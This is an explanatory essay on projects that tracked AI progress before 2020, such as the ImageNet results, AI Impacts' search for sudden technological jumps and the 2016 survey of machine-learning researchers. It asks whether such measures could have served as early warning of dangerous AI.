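# Projects that tracked AI progress before 2020, and whether they could give early warning

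## What a progress measure needs before it can warn anyone

Between 2013 and 2019, several small projects began tracking how fast artificial intelligence (AI) was improving. AI Impacts, a research group, gathered trend data and searched it for sudden jumps. A 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers when they expected machines to match people at various tasks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, charted published results in 2017. The AI Index began issuing regular reports, and the AI company OpenAI estimated the computation used to train the largest systems. Some of the people involved feared that AI might become dangerous faster than anyone could prepare for it. A record of progress could in principle give early warning of this, but whether it does depends partly on what it measures and partly on arrangements that have little to do with measurement.

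### Benchmarks and the ImageNet series

Most records of AI progress are based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test set with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare their systems. A familiar example is the ImageNet competition in labelling photographs, which ran yearly from 2010 to 2017. The best published score on a benchmark at a given date is called the state of the art.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers ran the contest. They collected photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check that each one showed an object from a list of 1,000 categories. Teams received about 1.2 million labelled images for training, then ran their programs on 100,000 test images and submitted the answers. The organisers kept the test labels secret. Each test image had only one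 official label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple. To avoid penalising a program for naming another object in the image, the organisers allowed five guesses per image and counted a mistake only when all five were wrong. The top-5 error is the share of images with such a mistake.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) plot the winning error for every year of the competition in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, their slides for its final year. The table's two right-hand columns show how far the error fell each year, in percentage points and as a share of the error that remained.

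| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall as share of previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

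The jump of 2012 came from a single entry, a large convolutional neural network trained by three researchers at the University of Toronto. The network learned from raw pixels what to look for, while earlier winners had relied on visual features that people designed by hand. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Nothing in the benchmark's own record pointed to the jump. Extending the line from 2010 and 2011 would have given a forecast of about 23% for the winning error in 2012. The organisers swapped some categories in 2011 and 2012, so the winning errors from 2010 to 2012 are not strictly comparable, but this does not affect the gap between the winner and the runner-up in 2012.

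A human baseline is the score that people get on the same benchmark. ImageNet's baseline comes from two people. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Many of the better annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds of dog or species of bird, or from forgetting that a category existed. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, which its authors believed was the first published result to beat people on the task. They added that this did not show that machines recognise objects better than people in general.

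AI could be said to have passed humans at ImageNet in any year from 2013 to 2017, depending on the human baseline, though most people remember only the 5.1% one. The winning system beat the less practised annotator's error rate in 2013. Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated the error of an imaginary pair who succeeded whenever either annotator did, which was 2.4% on the 204 images both had labelled. No winner beat that until 2017. These samples are small and the dates are rough.

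A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer shows progress. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues thought their datasets were far from saturated, since even the best result from any entry reached only 59% accuracy on the hardest category. Three years later ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017) announced the last of the competitions. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the classification contest's job as essentially done by then. The last two winners each gained less than a percentage point, which makes progress look slow, but the 2017 winner removed a quarter of the remaining errors. How fast vision seems to have improved in those years therefore depends a good deal on whether one measures percentage points gained or the share of errors removed.

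The maximum score was itself uncertain. In their sample of 1,500 test images, Russakovsky and colleagues put the share of wrong official labels at about 0.3%. Later reviews were more thorough, though most used a separate set of images that researchers use to check their models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that recent models had begun to match a corrected set of labels better than the original labels did. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), researchers reviewed every recorded mistake by two models with 90% accuracy and judged half of these answers to be correct. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, put the share of wrong labels at about 12% and found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category. These reviews count a single guess per image, so their figures can't simply be subtracted from the competition's.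 But they show that a benchmark can stop measuring progress well before scores reach 100%, and that its users may not find out for years.

Researchers still report ImageNet accuracy more often than any other number in visual recognition. Volkov and colleagues measured 91.3% accuracy on the original labels for EVA-02, a specialised image model, and 72.5% for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from 2026. A reader who followed only this benchmark would conclude that the general-purpose model was weaker and learn nothing about the many other things it can do.

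### Perplexity

Language models get a different kind of score. A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that researchers test such a model on text it has not seen, and that the better model is the one that gives the real text a higher probability. Perplexity turns this into a number. For a text of N words, where the model gave the correct words the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

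perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the text has four words and the model gives each correct word a probability of 1/20. The product of the four probabilities is 1/160,000. The perplexity is the fourth root of 160,000, which is 20. This means the model is as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. Unequal probabilities of 1/2, 1/20, 1/20 and 1/200 also give a perplexity of 20. If the model improves until every correct word gets 1/10, its perplexity falls to 10. A perfect predictor would score 1, but no model reaches that on ordinary text because the earlier words don't fully determine the next one.

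Perplexity needs no human labels, so it avoids the labeling trouble ImageNet had with strawberries and apples. But Jurafsky and Martin call it an intrinsic measure, one that rates a model apart from any use. To learn whether an improvement helps with translation or speech recognition, they write, one has to test the model in that application. A model also looks better than it is if test text has leaked into its training data.

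Perplexity is nonetheless back at the centre of the argument about AI safety. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The post included OpenAI's own figures. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to the logarithm of those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by roughly 2% a year and then by roughly 14%. Projects tracking AI progress in the 2010s would have welcomed such a clean curve, but it doesn't show which new abilities came with the change or whether any of them is dangerous.

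### What makes a measurement a warning

An early-warning system is a way to monitor signs of a danger, judge when they count, alert someone able to act, and have a response ready. The oldest practical experience comes from natural hazards such as floods and storms. The standard account is in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). UNDRR's *early warning system* lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, based on systematic data and assessment; monitoring and forecasting of the hazard; communication of the warning by an official source; and preparedness to respond. A failure in any element, or poor coordination between them, can make the whole system fail. The UN's current programme for extending these systems, UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All*, assigns each element to a different lead organisation.

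On this account, a thermometer or river gauge is only part of an early-warning system. An indicator is a quantity people watch because they think a change in it signals something else. The water level at a gauge far upstream is a leading indicator of a flood in the town below because it rises before the flood arrives. The number of flooded cellars is a lagging indicator because it rises only afterwards. A threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which someone must act. Lead time is the time between the warning and the event. If a flood takes six hours to travel from the gauge to the town and the town needs eight hours to evacuate, the warning will come too late even if the gauge works perfectly.

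The same indicator can lead one event and lag another. ImageNet's classification error lagged the breakthrough in neural networks, because it fell only after the Toronto team had built a better system. But it gave some warning of progress in object detection, the harder task of finding and outlining every object in a picture. The organisers added that task to the competition in 2013, and the winning score (higher is better) went from 23% that year to 44% in 2014 and 73% in 2017, as teams adopted the kind of network that had won the classification contest in 2012. Someone who had asked in late 2012 where else such networks might work would have had a year or two of warning.

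A warning system can miss an event or raise a false alarm. A more sensitive threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms, and people learn to ignore a system that raises too many. Suppose a rule for ImageNet had raised an alarm whenever the winning error fell by at least five percentage points in a year. It would have gone off in 2012 and, barely, in 2014. After 2015 it could never have gone off again, whatever researchers invented, because less than four points of error remained. A rule triggered by a fall of one third in the remaining error would have gone off in 2012, 2014 and 2015. Nobody can say which of these alarms were false, because nobody had named the danger that a better image classifier was supposed to signal.

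The UN's four elements therefore give five questions to put to any project that tracks AI progress:

1. What does it watch?
2. How early does that quantity move, compared with the event people worry about?
3. What level counts as a warning?
4. Who hears about it?
5. What do they then do?

The ImageNet competition was a good benchmark, but its organisers did not set out to warn anyone. It measured error on one task, and the error fell at the moment of the breakthrough. No error level counted as a warning. The people who heard the results were mostly researchers at a workshop attached to a computer-vision conference, and they responded by copying the winner. Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The response was prompt, but it sped up the technology.

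### The field between 2012 and 2017

ImageNet was the most visible of several advances in these years. Neural networks cut the error rates of speech recognition, and in October 2016 Microsoft researchers announced a system that transcribed recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one, years before many experts had expected a machine to do so. Alarm about AI also grew. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity. Meanwhile, companies and newspapers promised a great deal that the technology could not yet do, and outsiders had few ways to tell real advances from publicity. Results were scattered across conference papers, competition websites and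 company announcements, each with its own test set and scoring rule, so anyone who wanted to know how fast the whole field was moving had to collect them by hand.

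## AI Impacts: trend data and the search for sudden jumps, 2013 to 2020

Katja Grace collected some of this data in 2013, as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's researchers worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve themselves, and each improvement makes them better at the research. How abrupt this would be depends partly on how fast algorithms improve and whether they do so smoothly or in jumps. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked for clues in the improvements human programmers had already made.

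### Algorithms and hardware

Programs improve partly because computers get faster. Where she could, Grace used tests that ran old and new programs on similar machines. Elsewhere she estimated how much of the total progress came from faster computers and credited the rest to better algorithms. The table gives her main results, with chess and Go counted as one domain. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, and a stone is the unit of handicap in Go.

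| Domain | Rate of progress | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 5–15% a year | Small, since contests ran on similar machines |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half, on noisy estimates |
| Go | About one stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 digits a year over two decades | Unclear |
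| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Mixed integer programming, used in planning | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, since tests used modern hardware throughout |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy, faster in some vision tasks | No estimate |

Grace estimated that the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware. Algorithms therefore accounted for between a third and a half of the total, which anyone tracking only computer chips would have missed. She separated the two effects in chess. Rybka 1.1, the best chess program of 2006, rated about 200 points below Rybka 4.1 on equal hardware, so the difference came from programming. When the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to a much faster computer in 2008, the average rating rose by 120 points.

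Grace warned that such figures probably overstate the field's progress, because people write about algorithms that have improved a lot. One SAT problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, but João Marques-Silva, who published these times, chose his problems to show how fast solvers were improving. On practical and handmade problems that the SAT contests reused, solving times fell by an average of 35% over two years. Researchers also work hardest on what is measured, so Grace expected well-defined metrics to overstate the progress that people care about.

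Grace's conclusion about machine learning soon went out of date. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had written that vision and language programs usually plateau well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in an email that AlexNet's victory at ImageNet had stunned everyone in computer vision. Grace included both opinions and concluded that machine learning was making "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy in many areas. Two years later, ImageNet's winning error was below 4%. AI Impacts eventually added a note to its summary of the paper, warning that the findings dated from 2013 and that machine learning had since sped up. Grace's paper already contained evidence of the change, but only as a single anecdote alongside a long record of plateaus.

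### The project and its price series

Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, who later became well known for his AI safety research. The project grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument. The founders turned to AI when they realised how little research or writing existed on its risks. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, profiled the project for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute recommended a $49,310 grant from a programme that Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded.

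AI Impacts said its work was for researchers, philanthropists and policymakers. One question on its list was how much warning people should expect before disruptive change. Grace told Kumar that society could prepare better if researchers understood how fast AI was advancing. The project later ran the survey of machine-learning researchers described in the next section.

AI Impacts returned several times to one indicator, the price of computing. Forecasters often guessed when human-level AI would arrive by asking when hardware as powerful as a brain would become cheap, so they needed to know how fast prices were falling. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long-run estimates and concluded that the amount of computing a dollar could buy had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous quarter of a century. Grace (2017) then checked whether this was still true,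 since so many predictions assumed it. Recent data pointed to a tenfold improvement in about twelve years, which is growth of about 21% a year, down from about 78%.

Short-term trends in the cost of computing are hard to measure. A tenfold error hardly matters in a series that runs over many decades, but it can hide the whole change over five years. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* reports that benchmarks gave different answers after updates, many machines had no published release price, and quoted speeds were often theoretical. The researchers repeatedly got a result they could not believe, looked for the mistake and corrected it. They warned that this habit leaves in place any mistakes that make a result look believable.

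How fast prices fell also depended on the kind of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) covered graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks. It estimated that, at recent rates, prices would fall tenfold in 17 years for standard "single-precision" calculations, in 10 years for "half-precision" ones, which use shorter numbers, and in 5 years for half-precision calculations that multiply and add in one step. The fastest rate was arguably the most relevant to AI, because neural networks mostly multiply and add, and can often use the shorter numbers. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, lists earlier estimates ranging from about 6 to 15 years.

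This series could easily have misled people who used it as a warning indicator. According to Kumar, the project reasoned that AI should arrive later if hardware progress slows, so the 2017 result looked like a reason to expect more time. But prices do not show how much people buy, and AI developers were then spending rapidly growing sums on their largest training runs, as OpenAI's study found a few months later.

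### How the jump study worked

Anyone who relies on a trend line for warning assumes that the next point will fall near the line. If technologies often leap far above their past trends, the line gives false reassurance. AI Impacts spent about five years testing this assumption on the history of other technologies. A note to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) explains why this matters for AI. If advanced AI is likely to arrive in a large jump, it is more likely to be surprising and dangerous, and research should then focus on how to prepare or be warned rather than on when present trends will reach human level.

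A discontinuity, in their sense, is an abrupt advance that puts a metric many years ahead of its past trend. They gathered about ninety suggestions, some from readers. Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, offered money for examples, and the journalist Hsu, in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported payments of $50 to $500. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure:

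1. Take a suggested example, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin.
2. Choose a metric that the invention should have improved, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and find historical data.
3. At each data point, decide whether the trend so far is a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculate the average progress per year.
4. Work out how many years of such progress the new point represents, and subtract the years that actually passed.
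5. Record anything over ten years as a moderate discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one.
6. Judge whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to be a clear break from it. If so, the discontinuity is "robust".

For a straight-line trend, steps 3 and 4 come to this:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − years since the last value

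In AI Impacts' own example, a metric stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention took it to 800. At the past rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, and only five had passed, so the new point was 95 years ahead of trend. Treating the same history as exponential growth of a third of a percent a year gives about 81 years.

Several smaller rules affect what counts as a jump. The researchers subtracted the years that had passed, so a metric that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once does not count. They moved to a steeper trend line only after two jumps in a row. They also left out any point with fewer than two earlier points, because it had no past trend to depart from. This last rule is reasonable for studying history, but it is a serious limitation for early warning, because an AI system that does something no machine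 could do before has no earlier points for comparison.

### What the search found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, choosing those that seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred years. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020) describes each event, and the jump sizes come from the project's case studies.

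| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
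| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the figure for nuclear weapons. Grace told Kumar that the power of explosives per unit of weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and that the first nuclear weapons then doubled it more than eleven times. At 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would take about 6,000 years, which was the project's earlier estimate.

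The researchers found more large jumps as they kept looking. In 2015, according to Hsu, they had only two, nuclear weapons and superconductors. In 2016 Grace told Kumar that "big jumps are fairly rare", and the larger study mostly supports this. On average, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, even in trends chosen because they might contain them. A forecast that the next point will not be a century ahead of trend will therefore almost always be right. But these few jumps, which include the atomic bomb, accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

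Only two of the 21 areas concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. One was image recognition. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet, the winning ImageNet entry of 2012, between three and six years ahead of trend. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points the next year. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead. The lead is about four years on a logarithmic scale and about six if progress is measured as one divided by the error rate. AI Impacts thought these two scales more plausible than the plain percentage, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

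The baseline for this calculation is a single step of progress between two years of results, and AI Impacts called the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The plain percentage scale has a worse problem. A jump of more than ten years would have required error to fall by more than 26.4 points in 2012, when only 25.8 points remained, so even a program that labelled every picture correctly would have missed the cut-off. On the other two scales, an entry could have passed with an error below about 9.7% (logarithm) or 13.3% (reciprocal). The finding that AlexNet was not a discontinuity therefore carries little weight, because almost nothing could have been one in this short, fast-moving series.

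The chess evidence is much better. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish association's ratings of the best program each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose steadily, with no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress, and part of it came from the change of hardware described above.

### Objections and replies

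AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its sample is a poor guide to how common they are in technology generally. The researchers acknowledged this, describing the rates they found as a loose upper bound. They said their goal was to learn how easy it is to find large jumps and where they tend to occur. Because this bias would tend to inflate the rates, it strengthens the case that large jumps are rare, but the researchers followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

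The choice of metric is harder to defend. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives the 7,000-year figure for power per unit of weight, but it found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. Across the study, 13 of the 16 metrics that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, contained a jump of over ten years. Only two of the six metrics that came closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, contained such a jump. Perhaps people can push one feature very far if they give up others. The Paris Gun sent shells about 25 miles up, but it was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and its barrel needed frequent replacement.

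Fitting the trend also takes judgement. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial steamship, but AI Impacts had a long series only for British warships and measured the ship against that. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever more steeply and fit the warships better. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher outside AI Impacts, provided one check on such judgements with his own study, which he did in response to AI Impacts' list of suggested projects. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* set out to find inventions that might have caused jumps and to measure those jumps in years of past progress. AI Impacts credits him with detailed independent work on ship size and on the time taken to travel around the world, and Grace added a pointer to his comparisons of the *Great Eastern* with passenger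 and sailing ships.

The most serious objection to relying on trends for early warning is that a metric can improve steadily while its consequences arrive suddenly. Computer chess ratings climbed smoothly through 1997, but the best player became a machine within one match that year, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In transatlantic travel, the speed record itself jumped. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The one that did was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes produced a single large jump in the record for crossing the ocean.

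Grace thought that people could plausibly have predicted a jump of this kind. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Someone who followed the rocket trend in the 1950s could have seen that the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would jump as soon as rockets had the range. The study's most useful suggestion for early warning is to watch the quantities that must improve before a new technology can first be put to real use, because the record that people care about may not move until the last of them is high enough.

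New inventions also often changed the pace of progress more than the level. The highest temperature at which superconduction occurred had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the discoveries of 1986 and 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The airspeed record went from rising by 16 miles an hour each year to rising by 129. A change of pace can matter more than a jump, and it is easier to overlook because the earliest points on the new trend may be only slightly above the old one. OpenAI's perplexity figures, discussed in the previous section, look like this kind of change, since they sped up in early 2026 without a single large jump.

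### A current series: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The method can also be tried on current AI data. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The new model scored 174, according to Epoch's November 11 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That score was above the earlier trend.

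At 14 points a year, a five-point gain equals 0.36 years of progress, or a little over four months. AI Impacts would then subtract the time since the previous record, so the new model was less than four and a half months ahead of the trend, whenever that record was set. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the score a week later but did not raise it. A moderate discontinuity would have required a gain of more than 140 points, to a score above 309, which is about five times what the index gained between September 2024 and September 2026.

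A cut-off of ten years makes sense for bridges and ships, but for AI it would miss changes that most people would consider enormous. Claude Fable 5.2 would fall short even of a six-month cut-off, which is seven points on this index. If the cut-off were much lower than that, ordinary unevenness between releases would repeatedly count as sudden jumps. Like the chess ratings, the index also doesn't show which new uses become possible at which score.

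### A prior or a monitor

AI Impacts used the history of jumps mainly as a prior, an estimate of how likely something is before one looks at the particular case. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the researchers argued that large jumps are rare across technologies, so anyone who expects one near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, needs a special reason. They then examined the reasons that people had offered:

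- Intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm that somebody will suddenly find. The researchers answered that people have invented many simple things, and that few caused large jumps.
- AI might improve itself in an accelerating loop. They answered that feedback loops are common in the world and rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate it.
- Humans achieved far more than other apes after a short stretch of evolution. They answered that evolution was not selecting for the things that humans turned out to be good at.

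None of these arguments convinced them, though they called the question open and listed evidence that would change their minds. The replies all assume that AI resembles the technologies in the sample. That resemblance is the main point in dispute, and more data on ships and bridges cannot settle it.

The project paid little attention to AI itself. On the same page, the researchers wrote that they had not investigated some people's claim that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself several board games, was a discontinuity, and had not examined other recent AI progress closely for jumps. Their list of suggested projects, which Sempere quotes, described recent progress in Go as a particularly important case to check, but Go is not among the 21 areas in the published study.

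The project came closest to monitoring when it checked the price of computing in 2015, 2017 and 2020, but nobody had decided in advance what slowdown or speed-up should count as a warning, or who should act on one. The ten-year and hundred-year marks were for sorting past events. Grace took some interest in how people respond to warnings. Her bounties of August 2015 included a second offer, for cases of people trying to prevent a danger 15 or more years in advance. Hsu reported payments of $20 to $100 for these.

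## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

While AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for sudden jumps, Grace also surveyed the people who build AI about what they expected from it. She worked with her colleague John Salvatier and with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans of Oxford and Yale universities. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote that governments need to anticipate advances in AI to adapt their policies. Their examples were the millions of driving jobs that might disappear, the risk of hackers attacking vehicles, and new uses of AI by police and armies. Trends in hardware and benchmark scores already offered some evidence about the future, and the team thought experts' predictions would add to it.

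### Who answered, and how

The team invited 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between May 3 and June 28, 2016, 352 of them (21%) completed the paid survey, which took about twelve minutes. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on AI would not be more likely to reply. The team also looked up a random sample of non-respondents, who on average had more citations than respondents (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). Neither measure predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI, so these differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates.

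The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey had used a less demanding definition, machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The team asked a smaller group of respondents about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

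The survey also covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, and each respondent received four of them at random. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in under a year, even if none chose to.

Every question about timing came in two versions. Half the respondents gave the years in which they expected the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each person's answers therefore gave three points on a curve of probability over time. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's three points, and then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline dates are the years in which this average reaches 50%.

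### What the researchers expected

On average, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. They gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years. For 20 of the 32 milestones, they expected at least a 50% chance of success within ten years. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. The typical respondent saw a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

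Averaging respondents' probabilities gives considerable weight to a minority who expect AI soon. The average reached a 10% chance of HLMI after nine years, while AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists a median of 15 years among respondents who answered in years. Giving weight to that minority is arguably an advantage for early warning, which has to pick up small chances of something happening soon.

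The project also asked when machines could replace AI researchers, the step that could set off the intelligence explosion MIRI feared. The typical respondent who answered in years gave a 50% chance of this within 50 years. The typical respondent who answered in probabilities gave a 1% chance within 20 years.

The paper's 2017 version has a mistake in its supplementary table of job forecasts by region that could mislead policymakers about which jobs will be automated first. The table puts truck drivers 31 to 46 years from automation and surgeons 10 to 20. The abstract instead forecasts the automation of truck driving by 2027 and surgery by 2053, and AI Impacts' medians agree with the abstract, at 10 years for truck drivers and 30 for surgeons. The labels on three rows of the table seem to have been mixed up. The numbers beside "truck driver" fit surgeons, those beside "surgeon" fit retail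 salespeople, and those beside "retail salesperson" fit truck drivers.

### Two wordings, two dates

The wording of a question affected the answers more than almost anything else. The table gives AI Impacts' medians for both wordings.

| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
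| Full automation of labour | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

Respondents expected full automation of labour to come 50 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task. These forecasts are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. Respondents also expected HLMI to come ten years before machines could do the job of an AI researcher, which is impossible if AI research consists of tasks.

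Respondents also gave different forecasts when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. People asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, but people asked how likely it was within 40 years said 30%. The team knew of no research showing which way of asking gives better forecasts, so it averaged the two sets of answers.

These gaps are a serious problem for using expert opinion as an early warning. If a government had decided in 2016 to start preparing once the typical expert saw a 10% chance of such machines within 20 years, the HLMI question would have met the threshold, since the median answer was exactly 10%. The median answer to the question about full automation of labour was a thousand times too low. Both groups came from the same field and answered in the same two months. A survey threshold is meaningful only if it specifies the exact wording of the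 question, and even then nobody knows which wording to trust.

### Scoring the milestones in 2023

The HLMI forecasts will take decades to check, but respondents expected many of the milestones sooner. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Since "feasible" meant achievable within a year, he compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He found that AI had reached 10 milestones, while the median forecasts implied about nine.

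He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of how far a set of probability forecasts was from what happened:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] ÷ N

Here p is the probability the forecaster assigned to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Two milestones show how the scoring worked. Respondents gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. Levermore used the last percentage that a forecast had reached by five and a half years, without estimating the values in between, so he scored this forecast as 10%. He judged that AI had reached the milestone, so the penalty was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Respondents also gave AI a 10% chance of doing as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics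 contest for university students, within 15 years. Levermore rounded anything below 10% up to 10%, and AI had not reached this milestone, so the penalty was (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

Over all 32 milestones the experts scored 0.21. Levermore compared this with altered versions of their forecasts.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
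| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

He concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate on the overall pace and, more tentatively, on which areas would advance fastest. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in Asterisk magazine on the same forecasts, also called their forecast of the overall pace "just right".

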